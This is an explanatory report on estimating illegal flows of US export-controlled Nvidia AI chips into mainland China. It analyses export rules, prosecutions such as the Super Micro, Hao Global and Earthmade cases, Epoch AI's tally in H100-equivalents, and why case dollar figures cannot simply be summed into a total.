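# How many controlled AI chips reach China illegally, and why court cases cannot give the total

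## What is being counted, and how do controlled AI chips reach China?

An AI chip is a processor built to run many neural-network calculations at once, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. The best known are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese firm TSMC. Buyers rarely use one chip alone. Companies such as Super Micro and Dell mount several, commonly eight, in a server, a computer that also holds ordinary processors, memory, cooling and network links. A large data centre holds thousands of these servers.

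Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a licence before sending the most capable of these chips to China, arguing that the chips would help modernise China's armed forces and surveillance. Chinese companies still want them, and some chips arrive without a licence, but nobody has measured how many.

### Which chips need a licence, and since when

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Its first controls on advanced chips, dated 7 October 2022, also covered computers containing them, such as servers. The limit was based on technical performance, and Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, both exceeded it. A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, simplified the performance test and extended the licence requirement to many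 more countries. BIS would normally refuse applications to ship to China, under a "presumption of denial". Since the 2023 rule took effect, companies headquartered in China have also needed a licence to receive such chips at sites abroad. BIS restated this requirement in guidance of May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

Nvidia developed a slower chip, the H20, to stay within the limits, and sold it in China from 2024. On 9 April 2025, the US government stopped the trade by telling Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, puts Chinese imports of the H20 up to then at almost $18 billion. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in that quarter before the change, and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. The government granted some licences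 in August 2025, according to Nvidia's annual report, but by then China had begun to restrict H20 imports itself.

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January 2026, put this into law. It kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The chips must leave from the United States after an independent American laboratory has tested samples, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States.

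Little trade followed, at least at first. Washington began licensing small amounts in February 2026, but Nvidia said in its filing for the quarter to 26 April that it had earned nothing from the programme and did not know whether China would let the chips in. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper data-centre chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) to China, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

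| Nvidia chip | Position for export to mainland China |
|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Licence needed since October 2022; case-by-case review possible since January 2026 |
| H20 | No licence needed until 9 April 2025; licence needed since then |
| H200 | Licence needed throughout; denial presumed until January 2026, case-by-case review since |
| B200 (the later Blackwell generation) | Licence needed throughout; denial presumed |

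A chip's legal status therefore depends on when it was exported. Shipping an H20 to China was legal in March 2025 but illegal without a licence in May. Nobody can tell from the hardware whether an H20 in a Chinese data centre arrived legally. By contrast, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China under licence by the spring of 2026, so any H200 running in mainland China at that time had almost certainly come in illegally.

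### What counts as leakage

Leakage here means controlled AI chips that physically arrive in mainland China without the required US licence. Each part of that definition excludes some cases.

The word "arrive" distinguishes leakage from diversion, which is the redirection of chips from a declared buyer or destination to a forbidden one. Prosecutors can often show diversion from documents in the United States or Southeast Asia, but a diverted chip may sit in a warehouse, be seized by customs or go to another country. The word "mainland" excludes Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. Sending a controlled chip to Hong Kong without a licence breaks US law, but the chip is not counted if it stays there. The same applies to chips that a Chinese company's subsidiary receives in Malaysia without the licence required since 2023.

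The licence condition excludes the H20s from 2024 and early 2025, which Epoch AI estimates had as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s. It also excludes any trade allowed by the licences of 2025 and 2026, and the A100s that Chinese firms bought before October 2022. Chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies design and make in China are not counted either. All of this hardware does the same work in the same data centres as the smuggled chips, so a Chinese company's computing power is poor evidence of leakage unless the legal part is subtracted first.

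The law on remote access has just changed. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet while the hardware stays where it is. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing power in this way was not an export, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. Older sources, including Epoch AI as late as April 2026, therefore describe remote access as generally permitted.

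That description has been out of date for large users since 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it handles. One H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together and also covers later resales and changes of use. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule is meant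 to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The licence still applies to the chips, and Wiley Rein reads the rule as narrowing the old position without overturning it. A Chinese customer renting a few hundred H100s abroad remains below the rule's threshold. It is less clear whether some earlier arrangements were lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about them "contestable".

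Remote access still does not count as leakage, because the chips remain outside China. But the new rule may change how much leakage there is. Renting abroad has been the lawful alternative to smuggling, and a company that loses it has more reason to look for hardware in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with the risk of diversion as the stated reason, and this could reduce leakage. The rule was under three weeks old in early December 2026, and every published estimate of leakage covers the period before it.

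### The route, and who holds the records

A chip changes hands several times before it reaches the data centre where it will be used. Nvidia sells to what it calls direct customers, including server makers, distributors and some large cloud companies. These sell to indirect customers, which include smaller cloud firms, other businesses and public bodies. Diversion starts when someone in this chain gives a false destination for the chips. The buyer may be a real cloud company with data centres or a shell company with no use for servers. Brokers then arrange the onward shipment. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Barath Harithas, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, divides the smuggling route into four stages: the first purchase, customs, departure from port, and transshipment through other countries.

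The trade is less secretive inside China. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that left another country in breach of American rules, so dealers in China can advertise them. This gray market supplies technology companies and other end users who may never deal with anyone outside the country. Some end users arrange the import themselves instead.

Records exist at nearly every step. The difficulty is that each holder sees only a short stretch of the route.

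Nvidia knows what it sold to its direct customers, but for indirect customers it relies on estimates based on purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. Its published accounts do not show where its chips went. In 2025 they listed $10.1 billion of quarterly revenue from customers invoiced in Singapore, but the company said that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere", as Fortune (2025) reported, and that 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue billed there came from customers based in the United States. By 2026 Nvidia was sorting revenue by the headquarters of the direct customer, and it warned that the end customer and the shipping address might be somewhere else.

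Server makers and distributors hold orders, delivery addresses and usually serial numbers, but they can generally trace a machine only as far as the customer who took delivery. Exporters file declarations with the US government and must keep their records for five years. Those filings cover only goods that leave from the United States, but much of this hardware ships directly from Asian factories to buyers abroad. Under the H200 programme, for example, chips for China had to be brought into the United States specially for inspection, and a 25% tariff applied on entry.

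Freight forwarders normally have only the shipping papers, and banks only the payment records. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a survey of recent enforcement, treats a payment from a company that appears nowhere in the shipping documents as a warning sign, but spotting one takes both sets of records. Data-centre operators know which machines are in their racks and can log who uses them. The final owner in China knows exactly what it has, but American investigators have little power to make it tell them.

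BIS holds licence applications, which smugglers do not file, and the results of its inspections abroad. It made about 1,000 such inspections in 2021 across every kind of controlled product, according to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper concluded that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be, and proposed a register of exported chips to fill the gap. Without one, investigators have to piece together the chips' route case by case, using subpoenas and cooperating witnesses.

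### Dollars, chips and H100-equivalents

Writers on leakage use three units, and each gives a different picture of the same shipment.

Court documents tend to give dollar figures. A figure may be the manufacturer's price or the price a buyer in China paid, which Epoch AI estimates can be 1.5 to 2 times as high. It may also cover bare chips or whole servers. Counting chips avoids these problems, but an A100 from 2020 and a B200 from the Blackwell generation each count as one chip.

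The H100-equivalent, or H100e, deals with that by expressing computing power as the number of H100s that would supply it. Epoch AI bases the conversion on how many operations a chip performs per second on 8-bit numbers. An A100 is a little under a third of an H100e. For the Super Micro case, the largest prosecution so far, Epoch AI estimates that the alleged $2.5 billion of sales covered about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. It converts these to about 141,000 H100e, or about 1.8 per chip. If the other half were Hopper chips at one H100e each, each B200 would count as about 2.5 H100e.

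A billion dollars of smuggled chips can mean very different amounts of computing power, depending on the model. In the Super Micro case, an H100e cost about $18,000. China's legal H20 imports cost almost $18 billion for some 220,000 H100e, or about $80,000 each, more than four times as much.

The H100e also leaves out memory. The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory, which matters a lot when a trained model is answering users' questions. That helps explain why Chinese firms paid so much for chips that add up to so few H100e. The H200 counts the same as an H100, although it has considerably more memory. The chip count may be better for measuring the volume of contraband, but the H100e is usually better for measuring China's capacity to train models.

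Published figures also differ in the period they cover. A flow is what arrives in a given period, such as a year. A cumulative total adds up every arrival since some starting date, so it cannot fall even if smuggling does. The two most quoted estimates differ in this way. The Center for a New American Security's estimate is 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, while Epoch AI's is a cumulative 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025. The gap between them does not show that smuggling more than quadrupled, because the estimates cover different periods and use different units.

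The cumulative total of smuggled chips is also larger than the number still working, because chips fail. CNAS estimated in 2023 that about 5% of A100s in heavy data-centre use would break down each year, or roughly one in ten within two years. Repair is harder for an owner who cannot return a chip to the manufacturer without explaining how it got to China.

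## What do the prosecutions document?

The most detailed public accounts of chip smuggling come from criminal cases, because investigators can combine records from several companies along the route with the suspects' private messages. Most cases also include a dollar figure, but the figures measure different things. Some are the value of servers that an intermediary bought, and others are the value of servers that defendants tried to buy or the amount of money that reached their accounts. News reports often treat these figures as the value of the chips smuggled.

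These are the main cases up to 8 December 2026.

| Case, court and date | Status | Period | Hardware | Case amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro; federal court, Manhattan; March 2026, new indictment December 2026 | One guilty plea, otherwise alleged | 2024–25 | Servers with Nvidia chips | About $2.5 billion | Goods sold to an intermediary |
| Same case | Alleged | Late April to mid-May 2025 | Servers assembled in the US | At least about $510 million | Goods that reached China |
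| Hao Global (Operation Gatekeeper); federal court, Houston; December 2025 | Guilty pleas by the company and its owner | October 2024 to May 2025 | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million | Goods exported or attempted, combined |
| Janford Realtor; federal court, Florida; November 2025 | Alleged | October 2024 to January 2025 for the A100s | 400 A100s exported | $3.89 million | Money received from China |
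| Zheng, Kelly and English; federal court, Georgia; March 2026 | Alleged | October 2023 to early 2024 | 750 servers, 600 with controlled chips | About $170 million | Goods attempted; none delivered |
| Earthmade Computer; federal court, Los Angeles; October 2026 | Alleged | 2023–24 | Servers with controlled GPUs | More than $300 million | Goods smuggled to China |
| Singapore fraud case; Singapore courts; February 2025 | Alleged | 2023–24 | Servers thought to hold Nvidia chips | About $390 million | Goods sold to intermediaries |

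Most of these amounts are still allegations. A guilty plea establishes that the defendant committed the offence, but does not necessarily confirm every figure prosecutors have published about the scheme.

### Super Micro: $2.5 billion bought, $510 million traced

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro, a California company that prosecutors call only "the U.S. Manufacturer". In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged method.

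Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the machines in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. To get the orders through Super Micro's internal checks, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly produced false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

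Prosecutors say that Company-1, an intermediary in this scheme, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. They say that at least about $510 million worth, only about a fifth of that amount, went to China illegally between late April and mid-May 2025.

News reports often merge what defendants intended to divert with what arrived in China. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), for example, describes the charge as a conspiracy to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology. That may fairly describe the defendants' intent, but it does not give the value of what arrived.

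The other $2 billion or so may not have stayed in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. By the time Super Micro's auditors visited in August 2025, prosecutors say, the real machines had already gone to China. The defendants later used some of the same dummies to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

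Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 chips for $2.5 billion implies a price of about $250,000 for a server with eight chips. At that price, the $510 million would have bought about 2,000 servers, and the $2.5 billion about 10,000. If each of the "thousands" of dummies replaced one real server, the servers that reached China were probably worth at least $510 million and possibly several times that. But prosecutors have not said that each dummy replaced one missing server, or published a count of either.

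The official statements describe the quantity differently. The Justice Department's Washington announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the FBI's James Barnacle as referring to "hundreds of servers", but his statement in the New York prosecutors' version refers to "significant quantities". If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, the servers would have had to cost an average of more than $510,000 each to reach $510 million. That is possible for the most expensive machines, but it is about twice the average price implied by Epoch AI's estimate.

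### The December 2026 indictment

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one in the same case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and connects the scheme to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. This appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026).

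Shao runs a Chinese electronics company that prosecutors say has ties to Megaspeed and the Chinese military. They allege he paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the shipment of those servers to China. Some of the detail comes from private messages recounted in Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the Justice Department's announcement and press reports. Super Micro put a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's checks, and Liaw allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company instead. In July, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order another 256 servers.

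At $250,000 a server, an order for 1,000 would be worth $250 million. But the messages, as Inquisitr recounts them, concern orders that Liaw wanted placed, and a request for servers is weaker evidence than a record of their delivery.

The December indictment did not raise the alleged value of the scheme, which the Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) still puts at over $2.5 billion. The new charges therefore add a financier and an alleged customer to the March case, and a list of cases should count the two indictments as one.

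Sun is the only defendant who has pleaded guilty. On 8 October 2026 he admitted to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice. His plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not decide the case against the others or establish how many servers reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao are fugitives.

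Prosecutors have not charged either company. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process and says it has blocked Megaspeed since February 2025, the Straits Times reports. Megaspeed said in November 2026 that its business was lawful and that it had procedures for complying with US export rules.

Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The week before the new indictment, Huang told Congress that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. Nvidia has since delayed its quarterly report while it looks into possible export-control violations. A later section examines a separate kind of evidence, Nvidia's count of its hardware at Megaspeed.

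### Hao Global: exports and attempts in one figure

The Hao Global case is the best established in court of the American cases, because the company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, have both pleaded guilty. Hsu entered his plea in Houston in October 2025. The case was part of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, and the Justice Department made it public on 8 December, the day of President Trump's H200 announcement.

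According to the court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. That total includes both successful and failed exports, and the department did not publish separate figures. Some of the goods clearly failed to arrive. The government said it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash during the wider operation, but because that amount includes cash, subtracting it from $160 million would not give the value of the chips that got through.

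Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, less than a third of the value of the goods. The payments alone don't show whether customers paid for the rest through other countries or other firms, or didn't pay for shipments that never left.

Prosecutors also charged two other men in the operation, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. Workers in Gong's part of the alleged scheme replaced Nvidia's labels on the chips with those of an invented brand. Hsu's plea does not prove the charges against either man.

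### Janford Realtor: a chip count and a payment

The Florida case is small in dollars, but it is one of the few in which prosecutors give an exact number of chips and say the chips reached China. In November 2025 they charged four people over exports arranged through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that allegedly never dealt in property. The first two shipments took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, which would have contained ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

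The $3.89 million in the case is the money the defendants allegedly received from China. Dividing it by 400 gives about $9,700 a chip, but this is not a reliable price for a smuggled A100. Some of the money may have paid for the later shipments that never arrived, and the transfers may not include everything the customers paid.

The 400 chips provide only about 125 H100e of computing power. They are still a better documented example of leakage, as defined here, than a much larger purchase by a company in Southeast Asia, because prosecutors specify both the chip model and the destination.

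### Zheng, Kelly and English: an order that failed

The largest order in the next case was never delivered. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy servers from a California hardware company in the name of firms in Thailand.

In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million and signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China. Only 600 of them contained a chip that needed a licence for China, so the $170 million overstates even the value of the controlled hardware that the men were trying to get. English paid more than $20 million towards the order in January 2024.

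The seller became suspicious after English asked it to include Zheng and Kelly in an email discussion of the compliance review. It noticed that Zheng's company was based in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai firm was on the list of recipients. In February the chip manufacturer tried to confirm who would use the chips in Thailand and could not. The sale fell through. In April 2024 English tried again in the name of a second Thai firm, this time for 500 servers, and that order failed too.

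Messages between the men show what they allegedly intended. When Kelly drafted a note to possible partners that mentioned customers in China, Zheng told him to remove the references because they would attract the US government's attention.

All this may be strong evidence of a conspiracy, but it is not evidence of leakage, because neither order got any chips into China.

### Earthmade: goods, payments and one order

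On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a technology company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announces a three-count indictment that accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. This figure is supposed to cover goods that were actually smuggled, so it comes closer to measuring leakage than the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case.

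Prosecutors say that Lui and others bought the servers through Earthmade in 2023 and 2024, sent them through Malaysia and Singapore, and gave false information about the buyers and destinations. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, and that Lui allegedly ordered 27 restricted servers in one transaction for about $7.6 million.

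The $176 million was paid to Earthmade over a shorter period, presumably for some of the same servers, so it should not be counted as additional smuggling. The single order is useful mainly for its price, about $281,000 a server. If the rest cost about the same, $300 million would have bought a little over 1,000 servers, or some 8,500 chips at eight to a server. The average price could be quite different, though, because one order is weak evidence of the mix of models in the others.

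*US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (Prokerala, 2026) lists the charges as conspiracy to violate export controls, outbound smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, all of which remain allegations.

### Singapore: a fraud on the suppliers

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors used fraud law instead. In February 2025 they charged three men, Aaron Woon, Alan Wei and Li Ming, with giving the server suppliers Dell and Super Micro false information about where the equipment would go or who would use it.

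The $390 million in this case, like the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case, is the value of the servers that intermediaries bought under allegedly false pretences. There is less evidence about where the servers ended up. K. Shanmugam, then Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, said in March 2025 that they had gone on to Malaysia, but that the authorities did not know for certain whether that was their final destination. The fraud charges do not depend on the destination, because lying to the supplier is enough even if the servers never left Malaysia.

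### Why prosecutors choose these figures

Prosecutors have to prove that particular people committed particular offences, and then persuade a judge to sentence the defendants and order them to give up their gains. Measuring the market is not part of that job, which is why the amounts vary so much.

The main American statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, makes it a crime to wilfully export a controlled item without the required licence. "Wilfully" means roughly that the exporter knows his conduct is unlawful. The law also covers attempts and conspiracies. The value of the goods is not an element of the offence, so a jury could convict someone over a single server. In a conspiracy case, prosecutors mainly have to prove an agreement to break the law, which is why they could charge Zheng, Kelly and English even though both orders failed.

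This helps explain the two Super Micro figures. Purchases of $2.5 billion under a false end user are evidence of the agreement and its scale, even if nobody can trace every server to China. To say that $510 million worth reached China, prosecutors need evidence about particular shipments. They may have chosen those few weeks in 2025 because the records were good. The charges don't imply that shipments stopped in mid-May.

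The place of assembly probably matters too. The federal smuggling statute applies to goods leaving the United States, and the $510 million covers only servers assembled there. Prosecutors say "many" of the servers in the $2.5 billion were assembled in the United States, which suggests some were not. If Company-1 also sent foreign-assembled servers to China during those weeks, the $510 million excludes them.

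An export case can also end at Hong Kong: prosecutors do not have to show that the chips went on to the mainland.

Prosecutors trace what defendants received so that the government can take the proceeds of a crime, or property used in it, through a legal procedure called forfeiture. Transfers can also be the basis of separate money-laundering charges, as in the Florida and Earthmade cases. Bank records make these sums relatively exact, but they cover only what the defendants received. A broker who took only a commission might have received a small fraction of what the chips were worth, while a company that bought and resold the servers would have received the full price.

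Money plays a limited role in sentencing for export offences. Under the federal guidelines, the starting point depends mainly on the kind of control the defendant evaded, and the volume of commerce is one of several things a judge may consider. The amount of money matters more directly for fines, which can reach twice the gain from the offence, and for fraud, where the guidelines link the sentence to the loss.

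A minimum is enough for most of these purposes, so the amounts often come with "at least" or "more than". A prosecutor gains little in court by claiming another $100 million that the evidence may not support, and the claim would give the defence something to attack. Press releases, by contrast, are meant to attract attention and deter other smugglers, so they tend to lead with the largest amount that prosecutors can defend, such as the $2.5 billion of purchases. In the same case, the headline figure can therefore exceed the value of the chips shown to have reached China, while the court figure can be lower than the value of what the scheme delivered.

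The amount in a guilty plea may be too low, because the two sides usually negotiate the facts that the defendant admits. The defendant has a reason to resist a larger amount, and prosecutors may accept a lower one to avoid a trial or to get the defendant's help in prosecuting someone else. The $160 million in the Hao Global case, the best established of the large American figures, is therefore a minimum for exports and attempted exports combined. The value of the chips that reached China could be higher, or it could be lower because the figure includes attempts.

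## Why do the case amounts not add up to a total?

The amounts in the main criminal cases up to 8 December 2026 add up to about $3.5 billion, counting the Super Micro scheme once. That sum mixes servers sold to intermediaries, an order that fell through, exports that may have failed and money received from China. Even if every figure measured deliveries, the sum would leave out undiscovered schemes.

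### From cases to a total

To get from the cases to a total, an analyst would first put every case amount into a common unit, such as H100e, and multiply each by the share that really reached mainland China. Adding up the results and subtracting any chips counted twice gives the leakage that the cases reveal. The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all leakage that has come to light:

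> Total leakage = (sum of [case amount × share that reached China] − overlaps) ÷ detection rate

Suppose one case involves 1,000 chips and another involves 600, which add up to 1,600. If 80% of the chips in the first case and half of those in the second reached China, that makes 1,100 arrivals. If 100 of those chips were counted in both cases, the number of distinct arrivals is 1,000. The total is then 4,000 if 25% of the chips that reach China are detected, and 2,000 if 50% are.

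Case files give the amounts and sometimes contain evidence of how much reached China, but they rarely show whether another case covers the same chips. They can't give the detection rate, because that depends on the schemes missing from the files.

### Epoch AI's list

Epoch AI's list, published in April 2026, is the fullest attempt to express the known cases in one unit. It covers 2024 and 2025 and leaves out attempts known to have failed, such as the $170 million order by Zheng, Kelly and English.

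| Entry on the list | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 |
| Aperia (Singapore) | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Li Ming (Singapore) | About 5,600 | About 5,600 |
| Five sellers and brokers described by journalists | About 9,300 | About 9,200 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | About 1,600 |
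| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 |
| Total given by Epoch AI | About 157,000 | About 282,000 |

(The entries don't quite add up to the totals because of rounding.)

Super Micro and Megaspeed make up 89% of the computing power on the list. The other entries total about 30,000 H100e, so even large mistakes in them would hardly change the result.

Not every entry is a court case. The Megaspeed figure, almost two-fifths of the sum, comes from press reports about hardware that Nvidia could not find when it inspected the company's sites. When the list came out, prosecutors had not charged anyone over those chips or mentioned the company.

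### Chips that may not have reached China

The sum of the case amounts is too high because it includes failed attempts and false allegations. Excluding the known failures only partly fixes this, because many of the remaining chips have no confirmed destination.

The $160 million in the Hao Global case covers both completed and attempted exports. At about $250,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 5,100 chips. Epoch AI says the plea deal indicates that 1,776 chips reached China, so it counts only those, about a third of the number implied by the dollar figure.

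For Super Micro, the list uses the full $2.5 billion of purchases, although prosecutors have traced only about $510 million worth of servers to China. The true figure is probably well above $510 million. The March indictment (as quoted by Epoch AI) says that Company-1 could not store or use such quantities and that "most of the servers" it ordered for the defendants went to China. Some independent evidence supports this. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) relays a report that servers worth at least about $2.5 billion went to a Bangkok firm called OBON. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

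The power figures make it unlikely that all the servers were in use in Thailand, but they don't show that all of them went to China. Epoch AI's list counts the Super Micro entry as 141,000 H100e, while its statistical model assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the servers reached China. The low end of that range would reduce the entry to about 70,000 H100e.

The Megaspeed entry is much less certain, ranging from zero to 50,000 chips in the model. Grunewald notes that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the company's hardware after visiting more warehouses. If that is right, very little of the 111,000 H100e was diverted to China.

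The Aperia and Li Ming entries, worth $250 million and $140 million, add up to the $390 million in the Singapore fraud case. Where those servers ended up is unknown, but the list includes all of them, as about 15,600 H100e.

### The same chips in two cases

Double counting also makes the sum too high. It can happen when prosecutors announce the same case twice. Someone collecting headlines such as The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) might mistake the December charges for a new case and record $5 billion instead of $2.5 billion.

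Overlaps are harder to spot when one source counts shipments and another counts sales. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips had been sold in China over about three months, many of them in Super Micro servers. Those months include the weeks in April and May when prosecutors say the $510 million worth of Super Micro servers arrived. Some of the servers on sale may have come from that scheme and others from smaller smugglers, and the newspaper also mentioned Dell and Asus machines. Epoch AI could not tell how much the two sets overlapped. It left the newspaper's figure, which it puts at about 44,000 H100e, out of the list above and used it for a separate estimate based on sales inside China.

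The most important possible overlap is between the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. In April 2026 Epoch AI treated them as separate because Company-1 and Megaspeed appeared to be different firms, and because reports named Nvidia and a server company called Aivres as Megaspeed's suppliers. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) also describes Aivres as a primary supplier. Aivres is the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US trade restrictions. Its servers would not be part of Super Micro's $2.5 billion.

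The December indictment makes it less certain that the Megaspeed and Super Micro amounts are separate. The Justice Department now says that the defendants diverted Super Micro's technology "Including on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers". If every missing Megaspeed chip was also part of the Super Micro scheme, the list counts 111,000 H100e twice, and the sum would fall from about 282,000 to about 171,000. If half were, the sum would fall to about 226,000.

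But a link between the people does not mean that both entries count the same chips. A chip would belong in both only if it was in a server that Company-1 bought from Super Micro and was also among the Megaspeed imports that Nvidia could not find. Servers financed by Shao may have gone from Company-1 straight to Megaspeed's customers in China without appearing in Megaspeed's import records. In that case the entries would not overlap, even though Megaspeed was involved in both. The order for more than 1,000 servers that Liaw allegedly wanted to place through a Japanese company might belong to neither entry, and those servers could add to the sum if they were delivered.

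The chip models make a complete overlap look unlikely. Epoch AI assumes that B200s made up half of the 80,000 Super Micro chips and 80% of the 50,000 missing from Megaspeed, which is 40,000 in each case. A complete overlap would therefore require every B200 in the Super Micro scheme to be one of Megaspeed's missing chips. That is possible, but it would leave no B200s for the scheme's other customers. This is only a rough check, because the assumed mix could be wrong. Comparing serial numbers would show how many chips were counted in both cases, but nobody has published them.

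An analyst also has to avoid subtracting the same chips twice. If Nvidia did find all of Megaspeed's hardware, the Megaspeed entry is zero, so there is no overlap to remove. The sum is about 171,000 H100e either way.

Double counting causes a larger error when an analyst scales the sum up to account for undetected chips. At a detection rate of 25%, each chip counted twice adds four nonexistent chips to the total, so a complete overlap would add 444,000 H100e. The effect on Epoch AI's model would be smaller because the model already allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

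A newer report raises the same problem on a larger scale. The Information, citing two people who know the former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang, reported that Chinese companies had brought roughly 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into the country through deals worth at least $7.5 billion that she helped set up. Grunewald, who cites the report, says it is unclear how many of the chips were Megaspeed's. Adding them to Epoch AI's list of 157,000 chips would give a total between 240,000, if they include every chip already on the list, and 397,000, if they include none.

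### Prices, models and dates

Confusing the price in China with the manufacturer's price can make the total too high or too low. A broker known as William arranged an order for 2,400 chips at $120 million, or $50,000 a chip, which was the price in China. An analyst who assumed that the $120 million was the manufacturer's price and divided it by about $31,000, the cost of a chip in the Super Micro case, would get more than 3,800 chips, about 60% too many. Dividing an amount at the manufacturer's price by the price of a chip in China would give too few. Adding up dollar amounts has a similar problem. Another seller on the list, Leslie Zhou, handled about 2,000 chips that could add either roughly $50 million to the total, at the manufacturer's price, or $103 million, at the price in China.

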